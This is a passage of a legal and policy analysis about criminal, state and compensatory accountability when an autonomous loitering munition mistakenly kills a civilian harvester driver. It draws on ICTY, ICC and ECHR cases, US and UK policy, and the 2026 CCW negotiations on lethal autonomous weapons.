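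Suppose another officer had told the August commander that the munitions "sometimes go for tractors", and she launched over the harvest without asking for details. The ICTY might have found her reckless, but the ICC probably could not convict her, because she did not know that a civilian death would follow in the ordinary course of events.

Under Protocol I, a prosecutor must show that an unlawful attack caused death or serious injury, which Bo and colleagues think may be harder to prove when nobody can interpret the weapon's software. Under the Rome Statute, intentionally directing an attack at civilians is a crime even if everyone survives. Neither treaty makes neglecting precautions a war crime in itself, although a court may treat such neglect as evidence that the attacker meant to hit civilians.

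### Inferring intent from inaccurate fire

Attackers seldom admit that they meant to hit civilians, so judges sometimes infer intent from the weapon and where its shots landed. On 2 and 3 May 1995, after a Croatian offensive, the Croatian Serb leader Milan Martić had his forces fire Orkan rockets at Zagreb, each of which released 288 bomblets. The attacks killed at least seven people and injured more than 200.

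Martić's lawyers said there were military targets in the city. In 2007, the ICTY's trial judges held that this made no difference, because his forces had fired an unguided rocket with a wide spread from the limit of its range, about 50 kilometres away. It could not hit a specific target from there, and using it in a crowded city was bound to cause severe civilian casualties. The judges convicted him and sentenced him to 35 years in prison, and the appeal judges upheld the sentence.

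This reasoning would count heavily against a commander who knew that her munitions attacked four in five harvesters they met in low sun and launched them into an area full of harvesters. It helps a prosecutor much less when nobody knew about the fault. Martić's forces could have looked up the rocket's range and spread, and Martić had spoken publicly of attacking Zagreb. The August commander had a test figure suggesting that her munitions were accurate, and she had no reason to want to kill farmers.

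The trial of Ante Gotovina raised the question of how much inaccuracy proves an unlawful attack. Gotovina, a Croatian general, commanded an August 1995 operation in which his artillery shelled Knin and three other towns. In 2011, the ICTY's trial judges decided that a shell landing within 200 metres of a military target could have been aimed at that target. They treated shells landing further away as evidence that the gunners had aimed at the towns. They also relied on an order to put the towns under artillery fire, and sentenced him to 24 years.

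On appeal in 2012, the judges found that no evidence justified the 200-metre figure. Three of the five concluded that the rest of the evidence could not support the conviction, and acquitted him. They did not set another figure, so later courts have no agreed margin of error to apply.

A fixed margin of error can wrongly suggest an attack on civilians even when the weapon works normally. If 95 per cent of a gun's shells land within 200 metres of the aim point, 50 out of every 1,000 will land farther away even if nobody aimed at civilians. A prosecutor needs to show that more shells landed beyond that distance than the gun's normal error would explain, which requires data on the gun's accuracy.

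Distance is an even worse guide with the August munitions. The one that killed the driver hit what its software had selected, so its miss distance was zero. A court would have to compare the number of wrong strikes with the number expected from tests on the same kind of object in the same light. If the expected error rate were 2 per cent, 12 wrong dives in 600 would be normal. But if all 12 had hit harvesters in the evening, a court might reasonably ask why the army had kept launching at that hour. *Gotovina* is a warning against convicting people on an arbitrary figure, but it does not prevent a court from drawing conclusions from a pattern of errors supported by evidence.

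### Honest mistakes

Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes guilt only if it means the accused lacked the mental state the crime requires. If the August commander believed that her munitions would recognise carriers, she did not intend to attack a farmer. Article 32 does not expressly require her belief to be reasonable, so even a careless mistake could protect her from conviction at the ICC.

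The ICTY applied a stricter test to doubtful targets in *Galić*. The prosecution had to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. This test fits an operator who sees a vehicle on the video feed and lets the dive continue. The commander could not see the driver when she launched, so her mistake was about the weapon, not about him. A court would have to ask whether a reasonable person could have believed the munitions were fit for those fields, which *Galić* did not decide.

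The American inquiry into the attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, shows how a military may treat an honest mistake. On 3 October 2015, a US gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières trauma centre for about half an hour. The organisation counted 42 dead. The crew had meant to attack a building some 400 metres away that Taliban fighters had seized.

The inquiry, which the military published in redacted form in April 2016, described several failures. The crew had taken off in a hurry, without the list of protected sites. After a missile threat pushed the aircraft away from its planned position, the targeting system pointed to an open field. The crew looked for a nearby building that matched the description they had been given, and found the hospital. Shortly before firing, they sent its coordinates to headquarters, where staff had the list but did not notice that the coordinates were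 on it.

The inquiry found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted nobody. General Joseph Votel, who commanded American forces in the region, said the term "war crime" was typically reserved for intentional acts. That definition is narrower than the one in *Galić*, under which recklessness could have been enough. The military ran the inquiry itself, so no independent court tested its account of the facts or its reading of the law.

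Kunduz shows that a state can accept that its forces broke the law of war without treating anyone as a war criminal. The comparison with the August launch is limited, because at Kunduz people chose the wrong building and could have corrected the mistake while firing.

National law can cover less serious fault. Bo and colleagues note that some states criminalize certain negligent war crimes, while others use disciplinary measures. American military law defines simple negligence as failing to take the care that a reasonably careful person would have taken in similar circumstances. A commander who ignored the manual might fall below that standard. Negligence would be harder to prove against an operator who trusted a confusing display, because the system's design may have kept him from seeing the danger.

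Members of a state's armed forces also have immunity from ordinary prosecution for violent acts that comply with the law of war. Without that immunity, an honest mistake about a target may not be a defence. On 17 July 2014, a Buk missile fired from an area of eastern Ukraine held by Russian-backed separatists brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, killing all 298 people on board. In 2022, a Dutch court convicted three men of murder in absentia. It held that they did not have combatant immunity, so they would have been guilty even if they had believed the aircraft was military.

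### The reach of the International Criminal Court

Even a strong case might never reach the ICC. The court can normally act only if the crime took place on the territory of a member state or the suspect is a national of one, although the UN Security Council can refer other situations to it. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Turkey are not members. The court could still have jurisdiction over an American officer who committed a crime in a member state, but it has no police force to arrest her.

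Membership does not guarantee that the court can take a case either. When Ukraine joined in 2025, it used a transitional provision to exclude from the court's jurisdiction, for up to seven years, war crimes allegedly committed by its own nationals. The court also takes only sufficiently grave cases, and only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to deal with them genuinely. Its prosecutor declined to investigate a 2010 Israeli raid on a flotilla that killed ten people because she did not consider the potential cases grave enough. The death of one harvester driver would be very unlikely to pass that test unless it was part of a larger pattern.

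The driver's family would therefore depend mainly on national courts, especially those of the state that launched the munition. The Geneva Conventions require states to search for people suspected of grave breaches, whatever their nationality, and to prosecute them or hand them over, but an accident caused by an undiscovered fault is not a grave breach.

### Why command responsibility fits a machine badly

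Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty of a crime she did not commit herself. She is responsible if her forces commit the crime because she failed to control them properly, she knew or should have known about it, and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. The "should have known" standard appeals to people who worry that nobody will be held responsible for what autonomous weapons do, because a careless commander can be guilty even if she intended no crime.

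Command responsibility applies only if someone under a commander's authority commits a crime. A munition cannot commit one because it has no intent or knowledge, and the commander cannot punish it. Some scholars nevertheless compare a commander's relationship with an autonomous weapon to her relationship with a soldier. Bo and colleagues point out that this comparison conflicts with principles from the treaty talks, where states agreed that people cannot transfer accountability to machines and should not treat such weapons as human.

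Command responsibility also requires that a commander have effective control over her subordinates. She controls soldiers through orders, training and discipline. Controlling a munition might mean watching it continuously and being able to correct or stop it. Under that test, a commander who launched munitions without a radio link would have less control over them and so might escape responsibility more easily, which would be perverse.

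Command responsibility still applies when a person commits the crime. Suppose an operator in the battalion deliberately widened the target profile to include farm vehicles. If the commander ignored reports that he had done so, she could be responsible for his crime. If he had made an honest mistake, she could not be responsible under this doctrine, because there would be no crime for her to prevent or punish.

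Responsibility is less clear when the operator sees a harvester on the video feed and does nothing. Protocol I requires states to punish grave breaches that result from someone failing to act when they had a duty to. The states that negotiated the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions, so it is disputed whether letting a wrongful dive continue counts as committing the crime.

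Engineers are even further from the attack. Under the Rome Statute, a person who assists a crime must act "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and an engineer who overlooked harvesters had no such purpose. She might also have done much of her work before the war began, when the law on war crimes did not yet apply. If she adjusted the target profile during the war for a particular operation, a prosecutor could connect her to the attack more easily, but would still have to prove her knowledge and purpose.

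Many people may therefore have contributed a little to the driver's death without any of them being guilty of a crime. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* borrows the idea of an "attack surface" from cybersecurity, where vulnerability is a matter of degree. Accountability for unintended harm can be a matter of degree too. Even if no court could convict them, a commander might lose her command and an official who approved poor tests might lose his post.

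### State responsibility without personal guilt

Under rules the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Since a state acts through its soldiers and officials, the August launch is the state's own conduct, even if the commander exceeded her orders. Nobody has to prove that a particular person was guilty unless the rule in question requires a guilty state of mind.

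It is unclear whether the death breached a rule. Some lawyers read the ban on making civilians "the object of attack" as covering only deliberate attacks, so it would not cover the harvester. Bo and colleagues cite experts who find no such limit in the wording of the rules against indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks. A state might therefore breach those rules even if nobody meant the launch to harm civilians.

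States disagree about how to treat malfunctions. In a 2021 paper for the treaty talks, the United States said that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland argued in 2017 that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts and the resulting harm when their autonomous weapons malfunction or behave unexpectedly. These positions may be closer than they sound, because "as such" leaves room for a violation if the army was careless, and the Swiss paper refers to "unlawful acts" without specifying when a malfunction makes an act unlawful.

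In its judgment of 9 July 2025 on the downing of flight MH17, the European Court of Human Rights gave some guidance on mistaken attacks. Ukraine and the Netherlands had brought the case against Russia. The court found that whoever fired the missile had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. It did not need to identify that person, because Russia was responsible for the acts of both its own forces and the separatists. It held that Russia had violated the passengers' right to life because it had taken no measures to ensure that the missile crew could accurately identify military targets. It also held Russia responsible for failing to investigate the deaths properly.

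As with autonomous weapons, the decisive failure came before the shot. A state that supplies a powerful weapon without a reliable way to tell targets from civilians cannot excuse itself by citing the crew's honest mistake. In the August case, the judges might ask why the state allowed launches over working farms when it had tested the munitions only on roads in spring.

But the court was applying a human rights treaty, which it interpreted in the light of the law of war. That treaty binds members of the Council of Europe, which do not include the United States, China or Israel. Russia had left the treaty system and stopped cooperating before the judgment. The facts were also more extreme, since civilian airliners were known to be crossing the area and there was no sign that Russia had taken precautions. A state that had tested its munitions a thousand times could argue that it had taken reasonable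 care, and the judgment would not clearly defeat that argument.

A state can also breach its duties to review weapons, train its forces and provide legal advisers, even if nobody dies. But Bo and colleagues note that other states seldom complain about these breaches unless a more serious violation follows. Outsiders may never learn of them, because a state need not publish its weapon reviews. If a private company built the munitions, the state would normally be responsible for the company's conduct only if it had directed or controlled the work, or adopted it as its own. The state would still be responsible for its own failure to review the munitions.

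### Compensation without fault

A state owes reparation if it has broken the law. If it acted lawfully, the family of a civilian it killed may get nothing, although they have lost just as much. As a partial answer, the law professor Rebecca Crootof argued in her 2016 article *War Torts* that states should be liable for the harm under something like civil law, because autonomous weapons may cause what looks like a war crime without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. A stricter scheme would make the state pay for every civilian its autonomous weapons struck by mistake, even if nobody had been careless.

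Space law offers a precedent in a 1972 treaty, which makes a state that launches a spacecraft absolutely liable for damage it causes on the ground. In 1978, a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million. Canada did not have to show which component had failed or that an engineer had been careless. But it is easier to identify the source of the damage when a satellite falls on a foreign country than when a strike hits a farm where two armies are fighting.

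Armies already make voluntary payments without admitting they broke the law. After the Kunduz attack, the United States paid about $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured. In 1996, it agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians killed when the *Vincennes* shot down their airliner, or about $250,000 per person, to settle a case Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice. Victims' families can therefore receive very different amounts depending on who takes up their case.

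A fixed duty to pay would be fairer to the families and would give armies a reason to find faults early. But if it covered only autonomous weapons, it could encourage the use of other weapons that kill more civilians. Suppose a commander could attack the same carriers with autonomous munitions, with 0.12 expected civilian deaths, or with artillery, with 0.5. If her government paid only for deaths caused by the munitions, its finance officials would have a reason to prefer the artillery. A scheme that covered mistaken strikes with any weapon would avoid this, but it would cost more and states would be less likely to agree to it.

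Critics might also object that armies could be careless and simply pay for the harm, which would be a serious danger if payment ended the investigation. A treaty could prevent this by keeping criminal and state responsibility in place and requiring the state to report what went wrong whenever it paid.

### One launch under three states of knowledge

The table shows how these routes apply to the same death, depending on who knew about the harvester problem before the launch. In this scenario, the fields were full of harvesters and the commander took no special precautions.

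| Route | The commander knew | Only others knew | Nobody knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime under the Rome Statute | Possible, if harm was virtually certain | No, for the commander | No |
| Crime based on recklessness | Strong case | Only if she knew of a serious risk from another source | Very unlikely |
| Negligence or discipline | Yes | If she had reason to ask and did not | If she ignored an obvious gap in the tests |
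| State responsibility | Yes | Probably | Disputed; depends on the care taken in testing |
| Compensation without fault, if states created it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The commander who knew of the risk is in the most serious legal position. On an evening when each munition was likely to meet a harvester before a carrier, the chance of at least one wrong strike was over 99 per cent. That could meet even the ICC's standard of virtual certainty. She might argue that she directed the attack only at the carriers, but Bo and colleagues regard practical certainty that an attack will hit civilians as enough. The case against her would be much weaker if she had excluded the working farms and a harvester had unexpectedly crossed the boundary.

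When only the testers knew about the problem, the commander's legal responsibility depends on whether she had reason to ask about it. The law normally allows her to assume that the people who tested the weapon and wrote the manual did their work in good faith. The state does not have this excuse, because the testers were its own officials.

The launch's legality is least certain when nobody knew the weapon could fail in this way, because the launch may be indiscriminate on the ICRC's strict reading but only an accident on Schmitt and Thurnher's. The outcome may depend on whether the weapon was tested in conditions similar to those of the attack. Even if a court found that the launch breached the law of war, the commander would probably have committed no crime.

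### After the first failure

Once someone identifies the harvester problem, it is no longer unforeseen in later launches with the same software. Even before anyone finds the cause, a single strike can change the risk a great deal.

Suppose officials believed before the launch that there was a 1 per cent chance of a hidden fault involving harvesters. With the fault, the weapon would hit a harvester in 80 per cent of launches like the one in August, and without it, random error would cause such a hit in 1 per cent of them. The overall chance of hitting a harvester was then 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 1.8 per cent.

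After a munition hits a harvester, the chance that the fault exists rises to 0.008/0.0179, or about 45 per cent. The chance that an identical launch the next evening will hit another harvester is about 36 per cent, 20 times the chance before the first strike. A commander who knew about the first strike and repeated the launch without changing anything could hardly call the second death unforeseen. She might well be reckless under the *Galić* standard, but she would probably not meet the ICC's standard, since 36 per cent is far from virtual certainty.

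Units may learn of the first mistaken strike at different times. If no one was watching the video feed, the battalion that launched the munition may believe it hit a carrier. A neighbouring battalion may launch another an hour later without having heard of the mistake. The state's duty to take constant care must therefore include finding out what its munitions have hit and passing on warnings quickly. Otherwise an army could keep each new death unforeseen by not investigating its strikes.

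It is also uncertain how much people should learn from a first failure. A strike on a harvester at sunset is plainly a warning about other harvesters at sunset, probably about tractors, and perhaps about harvesters at noon, but hardly about a school bus in fog. When a Patriot battery shot down the F-18 in 2003, ten days after the loss of the Tornado, the Army already had good reason to distrust the system's classifications, but the second failure had different causes. A court would excuse nearly every new accident if it defined the warning too narrowly, and would forbid the weapon after any fault if it defined the warning too broadly.

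The most defensible course after the first strike is to suspend launches in similar conditions until engineers find the cause. If the battalion is attacked and has no other weapon, its commander may still be able to launch lawfully over land where there are no harvesters. Other armies that use the munitions need a warning. A state that keeps supplying them to an ally, knowing the ally will use them over a harvest, could be responsible for assisting the ally's violations, although lawyers disagree about whether the state must also intend to help.

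### When the records are missing

Investigators have to establish what each person knew at six o'clock. The commander may remember asking about farm machinery, but if nobody recorded her question and the answer, she may be unable to prove it. The missing record would usually help her in a criminal trial, because the prosecution has to prove guilt, but it could count against her in a disciplinary inquiry or a public argument about the launch.

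Autonomous weapons could leave better records than soldiers do. The United Kingdom told the treaty talks in 2018 that automatic recording might improve accountability by giving investigators better evidence. A log could contain the software version, the confidence threshold, the boundaries of the area and the score the munition gave the harvester. However, a loitering munition destroys itself when it strikes, so anything it has not transmitted is lost. A recording would show what the software matched, but not necessarily why.

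The state controls most of the records, and outside investigators usually depend on it to release them. Bo and colleagues report criticism that military inquiries have too often described harmful incidents as regrettable accidents when the cause was misconduct or a wider problem. When few people understand the software, that conclusion is easier to reach and harder to challenge. Bo and colleagues recommend adding administrative and safety investigations to criminal ones, because they can examine training, testing and procurement even when nobody is suspected of a crime.

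International judges can sometimes rely on circumstantial evidence when direct evidence is missing. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice ruled that Albania's control of the waters did not by itself prove that it knew about the mines. But because Albania also controlled access to the evidence, the court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial proof. It concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge and held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships.

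The same approach could help the harvester driver's family if the state refused to release its test records. Judges might infer that the records contained a warning, especially if other documents showed that testers had flown the munitions near farms. They could not fairly infer this just because the software was opaque or a log had burned with the munition. To show that nobody had known of the risk, a state would need to preserve the test results, the warnings it had sent and each unit's questions before it had any reason to hide them.

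## What states have ordered and agreed

A binding rule on whether the August commander may launch would spare her from choosing between the ICRC's reading of the law and Schmitt and Thurnher's, but no treaty yet contains one. Some governments have given their own forces orders about autonomous weapons, and these can forbid a launch that international law might allow. In September 2026, states also agreed on the outline of a possible international instrument, but it is not binding, and both sides can interpret much of it as supporting their own view.

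### The American directive

The best-known national order is Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The department can change it again without a vote in Congress, although a law of December 2023 requires the secretary of defence to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days. The Pentagon's definitions were still under debate in 2026, when Tan argued against overhauling them. An American commander needs to check which text is in force before relying on her training.

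Under the 2023 text, the military must design autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They need not approve each strike. They may exercise that judgement at launch, as in August, if the weapon and the training make a real judgement possible. The table applies the main requirements to the August munitions.

| Requirement in the 2023 text | For the August munitions |
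|---|---|
| Realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts | Trials with decoys and jamming, and over farmland if units will fight there |
| Performance as anticipated in realistic conditions | The munitions treat carriers and other vehicles as the trials led people to expect |
| Attacks that stay within the time and area the commander intends | A munition that cannot do so must break off or ask the operator for further instructions |
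| Design that makes failures less likely and less harmful | Measures such as self-deactivation and an abort command |
| Training in what the weapon can and cannot do | The battalion learns about the harvesters, if anyone knows about them |
| Senior approval before development and again before fielding | The munitions reach the battalion only after both approvals |

The directive's words "as anticipated" are the most relevant to unforeseen failures. A munition that dives at a harvester has not performed as anticipated. But the directive treats anticipated performance as an aim of design and testing, and does not require the commander to confirm it at each launch. It also requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, which implies that some will happen. This puts the directive closer to Schmitt and Thurnher than to the ICRC. But if officials approved the munitions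 for farmland in every season on the basis of trials on spring roads, the tests were not realistic, and responsibility for the mistake lies with those officials before the commander.

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals, each time with a third official. Some weapons are exempt, such as the supervised guns that protect a crewed ship from incoming missiles, but the August munitions would not be. A new version of an approved weapon needs another senior review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those the officials considered, so moving the munitions from steppe to farmland could require one.

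In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review but not the legal review. The waiver leaves the separate rules on testing in force, but it may weaken them in practice, because officials outside the programme would have asked to see the test results at the senior review, and the Pentagon's test office has already lost staff. The law of war still applies, so anyone who launches a weapon under a waiver must take the precautions that law requires, and the directive repeats that duty.

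### British policy

The United Kingdom has published a looser rule. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy statement, the Ministry of Defence called it unacceptable for weapons to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement could mean real-time supervision, or control through limits that people set before the weapon starts work. The August commander set an area, a time and a type of target, so she could say that she had been involved, but the British phrase does not settle whether she was involved enough for an attack during a harvest.

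JSP 936, a 2024 directive, adds rules for AI across British defence, including the appointment of senior officers who answer for the responsible use of AI. Unlike the United States, the United Kingdom has a treaty duty to review new weapons, because it is a party to Protocol I.

In a debate recorded in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), British diplomats proposed that the international text cover guidance, training and instructions for the whole chain of command, "in particular for those operating" the weapons. They also wanted a weapon's behaviour to be explainable to the people who decide on its development and use, a standard that a test log readable only by the manufacturer would not meet.

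### The text of September 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years drafting "elements" of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group adopted them by consensus, officially on 4 September 2026. The delegates had agreed to stop the clock, and according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

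The elements are based on a working draft that the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised repeatedly. The December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers a combination of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target". According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair said that the definition depended on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for.

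He also recorded that the experts took "specific group of targets" to mean a group that the people planning the attack had themselves determined, such as a particular formation. A weapon that chooses its own targets from a general class would still fall within the definition. The August launch shows why this distinction could cause trouble. The commander was after one enemy company, a formation she had identified, but her munitions searched for a class of target, boxy hulls with hot engines. On the chair's account, the munitions are covered because they can choose from a class. A government that wanted to escape the rules would stress that the commander was attacking a specific company.

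#### "Anticipated and limited"

Paragraph 32 of the July draft contained the phrase that matters most for unforeseen failures. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the paragraph as a ban on using these weapons where their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law). On the last day of the talks, Türkiye still listed paragraph 32 among those containing the word "must". Human Rights Watch describes the adopted version more generally, as restricting systems that cannot comply with the law.

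The July wording favours the ICRC, which wanted it kept as an expression of the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. But it could ban either any weapon whose effects cannot be both anticipated and limited, or only a weapon whose effects can be neither anticipated nor limited. The first reading is better. The forces that fired Orkan rockets at Zagreb could anticipate how widely the bomblets would scatter but could not limit it, and the second reading would not ban an autonomous weapon with the same fault.

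The ICRC and Schmitt and Thurnher disagree about what IHL requires the user to know, but they could all accept the words "as required by IHL" because the wording fits either view. It therefore does not settle whether the commander who had never heard of the harvester fault knew enough to launch the weapon lawfully.

#### "Predictable"

The July draft also required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, but the adopted text does not. Human Rights Watch reports that states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes that removed these requirements, along with references to design, development and ethics.

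Two days before adoption, most speakers wanted to keep some version of these words, but many worried about how much they would require. France, Australia, Singapore and Japan favoured a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". The United Kingdom pointed out that none of the terms had a distinct legal meaning, and that engineers use "traceable" for reconstructing how a system reached an output, not for finding the person to blame. Ukraine, whose forces are using drones in a war, said the requirement "reflects ordinary common sense", since anyone responsible in the chain of command would want a predictable and reliable weapon.

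The deletion helps states that want fewer restrictions, but it may change the law less than it seems. A speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security told the same meeting that the ability to anticipate effects "essentially means predictability". Nobody can judge whether expected harm is excessive without some ability to foresee it. A government defending the August launch might still cite the deletion as proof that states had refused to require predictability. But Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text did not alter existing obligations, and if that is right, the deletion did not alter them either.

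The deletion does remove a clear instruction to the state. A requirement that the munitions be adequately predictable would have given reviewers a reason to refuse them, or to limit them to the conditions of the trials, long before the commander had to decide whether to launch.

#### "Can be understood"

A small change to the draft on 3 September matters for known failures. The chair explained that states could hardly ensure that people understood a weapon, so the draft now required them to ensure that it "can be understood", according to the United Nations transcript of that day. A week later, he presented the adopted report to a preparatory meeting and described a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "in different circumstances can be understood", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

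This wording counts against a weapon that nobody, including its makers, can understand, and so supports part of the ICRC's case. It helps much less when others know of a fault but the commander has not been told. If the testers had a full record of the harvester fault, the munition's effects could be understood, just not by her. The words "in different circumstances" are more useful, because an army that understood how its munitions behaved on spring roads but not during a harvest would struggle to claim that it met the requirement for August.

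#### "Control and human judgment"

The adopted text treats human control and judgment as necessary for complying with the law. This supports the view that the law requires people to evaluate an attack and does not merely require lawful results. It would count against the commander who launched on her planning software's instruction.

It is less clear how much judgement is enough. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that Washington sought flexibility on this point. Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and judgement create no standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct human control. It also understood the text to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has already authorised. The August launch could fit that description exactly, because the commander had authorised an area, a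 time and a target. But setting parameters cannot be enough by itself, or a commander could satisfy the rule by authorising an area the size of a province.

### The resolution and the Review Conference

In October 2026, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument. It had the support of 163 states, according to an ICRC statement quoted by the Turkish outlet Anews. In a more cautious resolution the previous year, the General Assembly had called on the parties to the CCW to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

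Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) records that 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024, with three against and 15 abstaining. A similar number backed the 2026 resolution, so the count alone does not show growing support, but the later request was more ambitious. The 2024 resolution arranged a meeting in New York, whereas the 2026 one asked for negotiations. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so they put pressure on governments but do not determine what a commander may launch.

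The CCW held its Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 November. Before it opened, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press. Campaigners wanted states to finish the negotiations within a year. Because the CCW works by consensus, any one of its 128 parties could block them. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted 66 parties ready to negotiate on the basis of the elements. By the September meeting, a majority of 70 parties were ready, but this did not change the outcome.

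The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 they will recommend its legal form, which might be a binding protocol or a set of guidelines. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had missed the chance to begin treaty negotiations at once.

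### The reasons for and against a treaty

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed immediate treaty negotiations, arguing mainly that the law already covers these weapons. At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia said that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should decide how to keep its weapons under human control. Reuters reports that Russia and the United States prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. Israel argued in earlier rounds of the talks that existing law was adequate and that autonomy could make attacks more precise.

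This argument is partly persuasive. If the munitions would hit fewer farmers than artillery would, a badly drafted ban could lead to more deaths. A rule written in 2027 might also fit the software of 2035 poorly. But calling existing law adequate does not answer the question raised by the August launch, because lawyers who agree that the law applies still disagree about whether the commander broke it.

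Austria made the opposing case at the same meeting. It wanted legal clarity instead of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", and it argued that another round of discussion would not resolve the issues the experts had failed to settle in their last week. Brazil's ambassador complained that the technology was advancing faster than the diplomacy. The ICRC asked the experts to add its proposed limits on targets to the text, so that it would do more than restate existing law.

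Treaty supporters could also turn to the General Assembly, which Stop Killer Robots had identified as an alternative if consensus failed, according to an Anews explainer published after the conference. No single state could block negotiations there. A treaty made that way could be stricter, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the main opponents could stay out. A weaker CCW protocol that the United States and Russia accepted might protect more civilians than a stronger treaty that they ignored. But it would have to impose new requirements, because a protocol that only called on states to follow existing law "as appropriate" would protect no additional civilians.

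### What a commander can rely on now

For now, a commander's firmest instructions come from her own government. The table shows how five launches by an American battalion compare under the 2023 directive and under the law of war.

| Launch | Under the 2023 directive | Under international law |
|---|---|---|
| Approved munitions over an empty plain in January | Allowed | Few lawyers would object |
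| Munitions without senior approval or a waiver, over the same plain | Forbidden | Could be lawful |
| Approved munitions after a major software change, without new tests, over the same plain | Forbidden | Could be lawful |
| Approved munitions over working farms in August, when nobody knew of the fault | Allowed if the approval covered such conditions | Disputed |
| Approved munitions over working farms in August, when the commander knew of the fault | Approval gives no excuse | Hard to defend |

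In the second and third cases, the directive forbids something that would probably harm nobody. That is a reasonable tradeoff for a rule that people can apply without first settling what "indiscriminate" means. An officer who broke it could be disciplined for disobeying orders without having committed a war crime. If the commander in the third case were British, her state might also have breached its treaty duty to review the altered weapon.

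The commander gets the least help in the fourth case, where she needs it most. National approval is good evidence that she acted reasonably, but neither it nor a favourable weapon review excuses her from asking which conditions the trials covered.

### Wording that would settle more

The experts could make the commander's position clearer by specifying who must understand the weapon. They should replace "can be understood" with a duty to give the person who activates the weapon the information she needs, including known failures and gaps in testing. The state would then be at fault if it failed to pass on the harvester warning, and the commander would be at fault if she received it and ignored it.

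A second choice concerns testing. Australia, Ukraine and others wanted the text to call for realistic simulations, while Spain would have required testing without further detail. The speaker for Utrecht University objected to the removal of the word "variable" and suggested testing in "representative and anticipated" environments. The difference matters because trials on real roads in spring can be realistic without representing conditions during a harvest. Under Utrecht's wording, testing would also need to be repeated after each important software change. The United Kingdom proposed roughly the same thing when it asked for new reviews of modifications with a "material impact".

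The experts also have to decide how precisely a commander must anticipate an effect. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that in the civil law of negligence, the defendant must have been able to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it came about, so an AI system's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. The paper concludes that a responsible official could not deploy such a system without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it. Applied to weapons, this reasoning would prevent an army from defending a mistaken strike on the grounds that nobody had thought of a low sun, but taken too far it would make every mistaken strike foreseeable. A workable rule would require commanders to anticipate mistaken strikes on the kinds of civilian object that are common in the area.

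Such a clause might read, "A person may activate the weapon only if she has established that no civilian can come within its reach, or has evidence from representative trials of how it treats the civilian objects she should expect there." The clause would allow the January launch on the first ground. It would allow the August launch on the second if testers had flown the munitions over a harvest and found no fault, even if a rare one remained. It would forbid the August launch if they had tested the munitions only on roads in spring, whether or not anybody had heard of the harvesters. The rules on proportionality and precautions would still apply. Armies would argue about what "representative" means, but the dispute would be about test records, which people can inspect.

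The experts can test whatever wording they choose before 2028. UNIDIR ran workshops during the September session in which delegates worked through realistic scenarios and accompanying legal questions, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). The experts could give military lawyers from ten countries a draft clause and the facts of the August launch, then ask each one separately whether the commander may launch. The clause would need redrafting if the lawyers split five to five.
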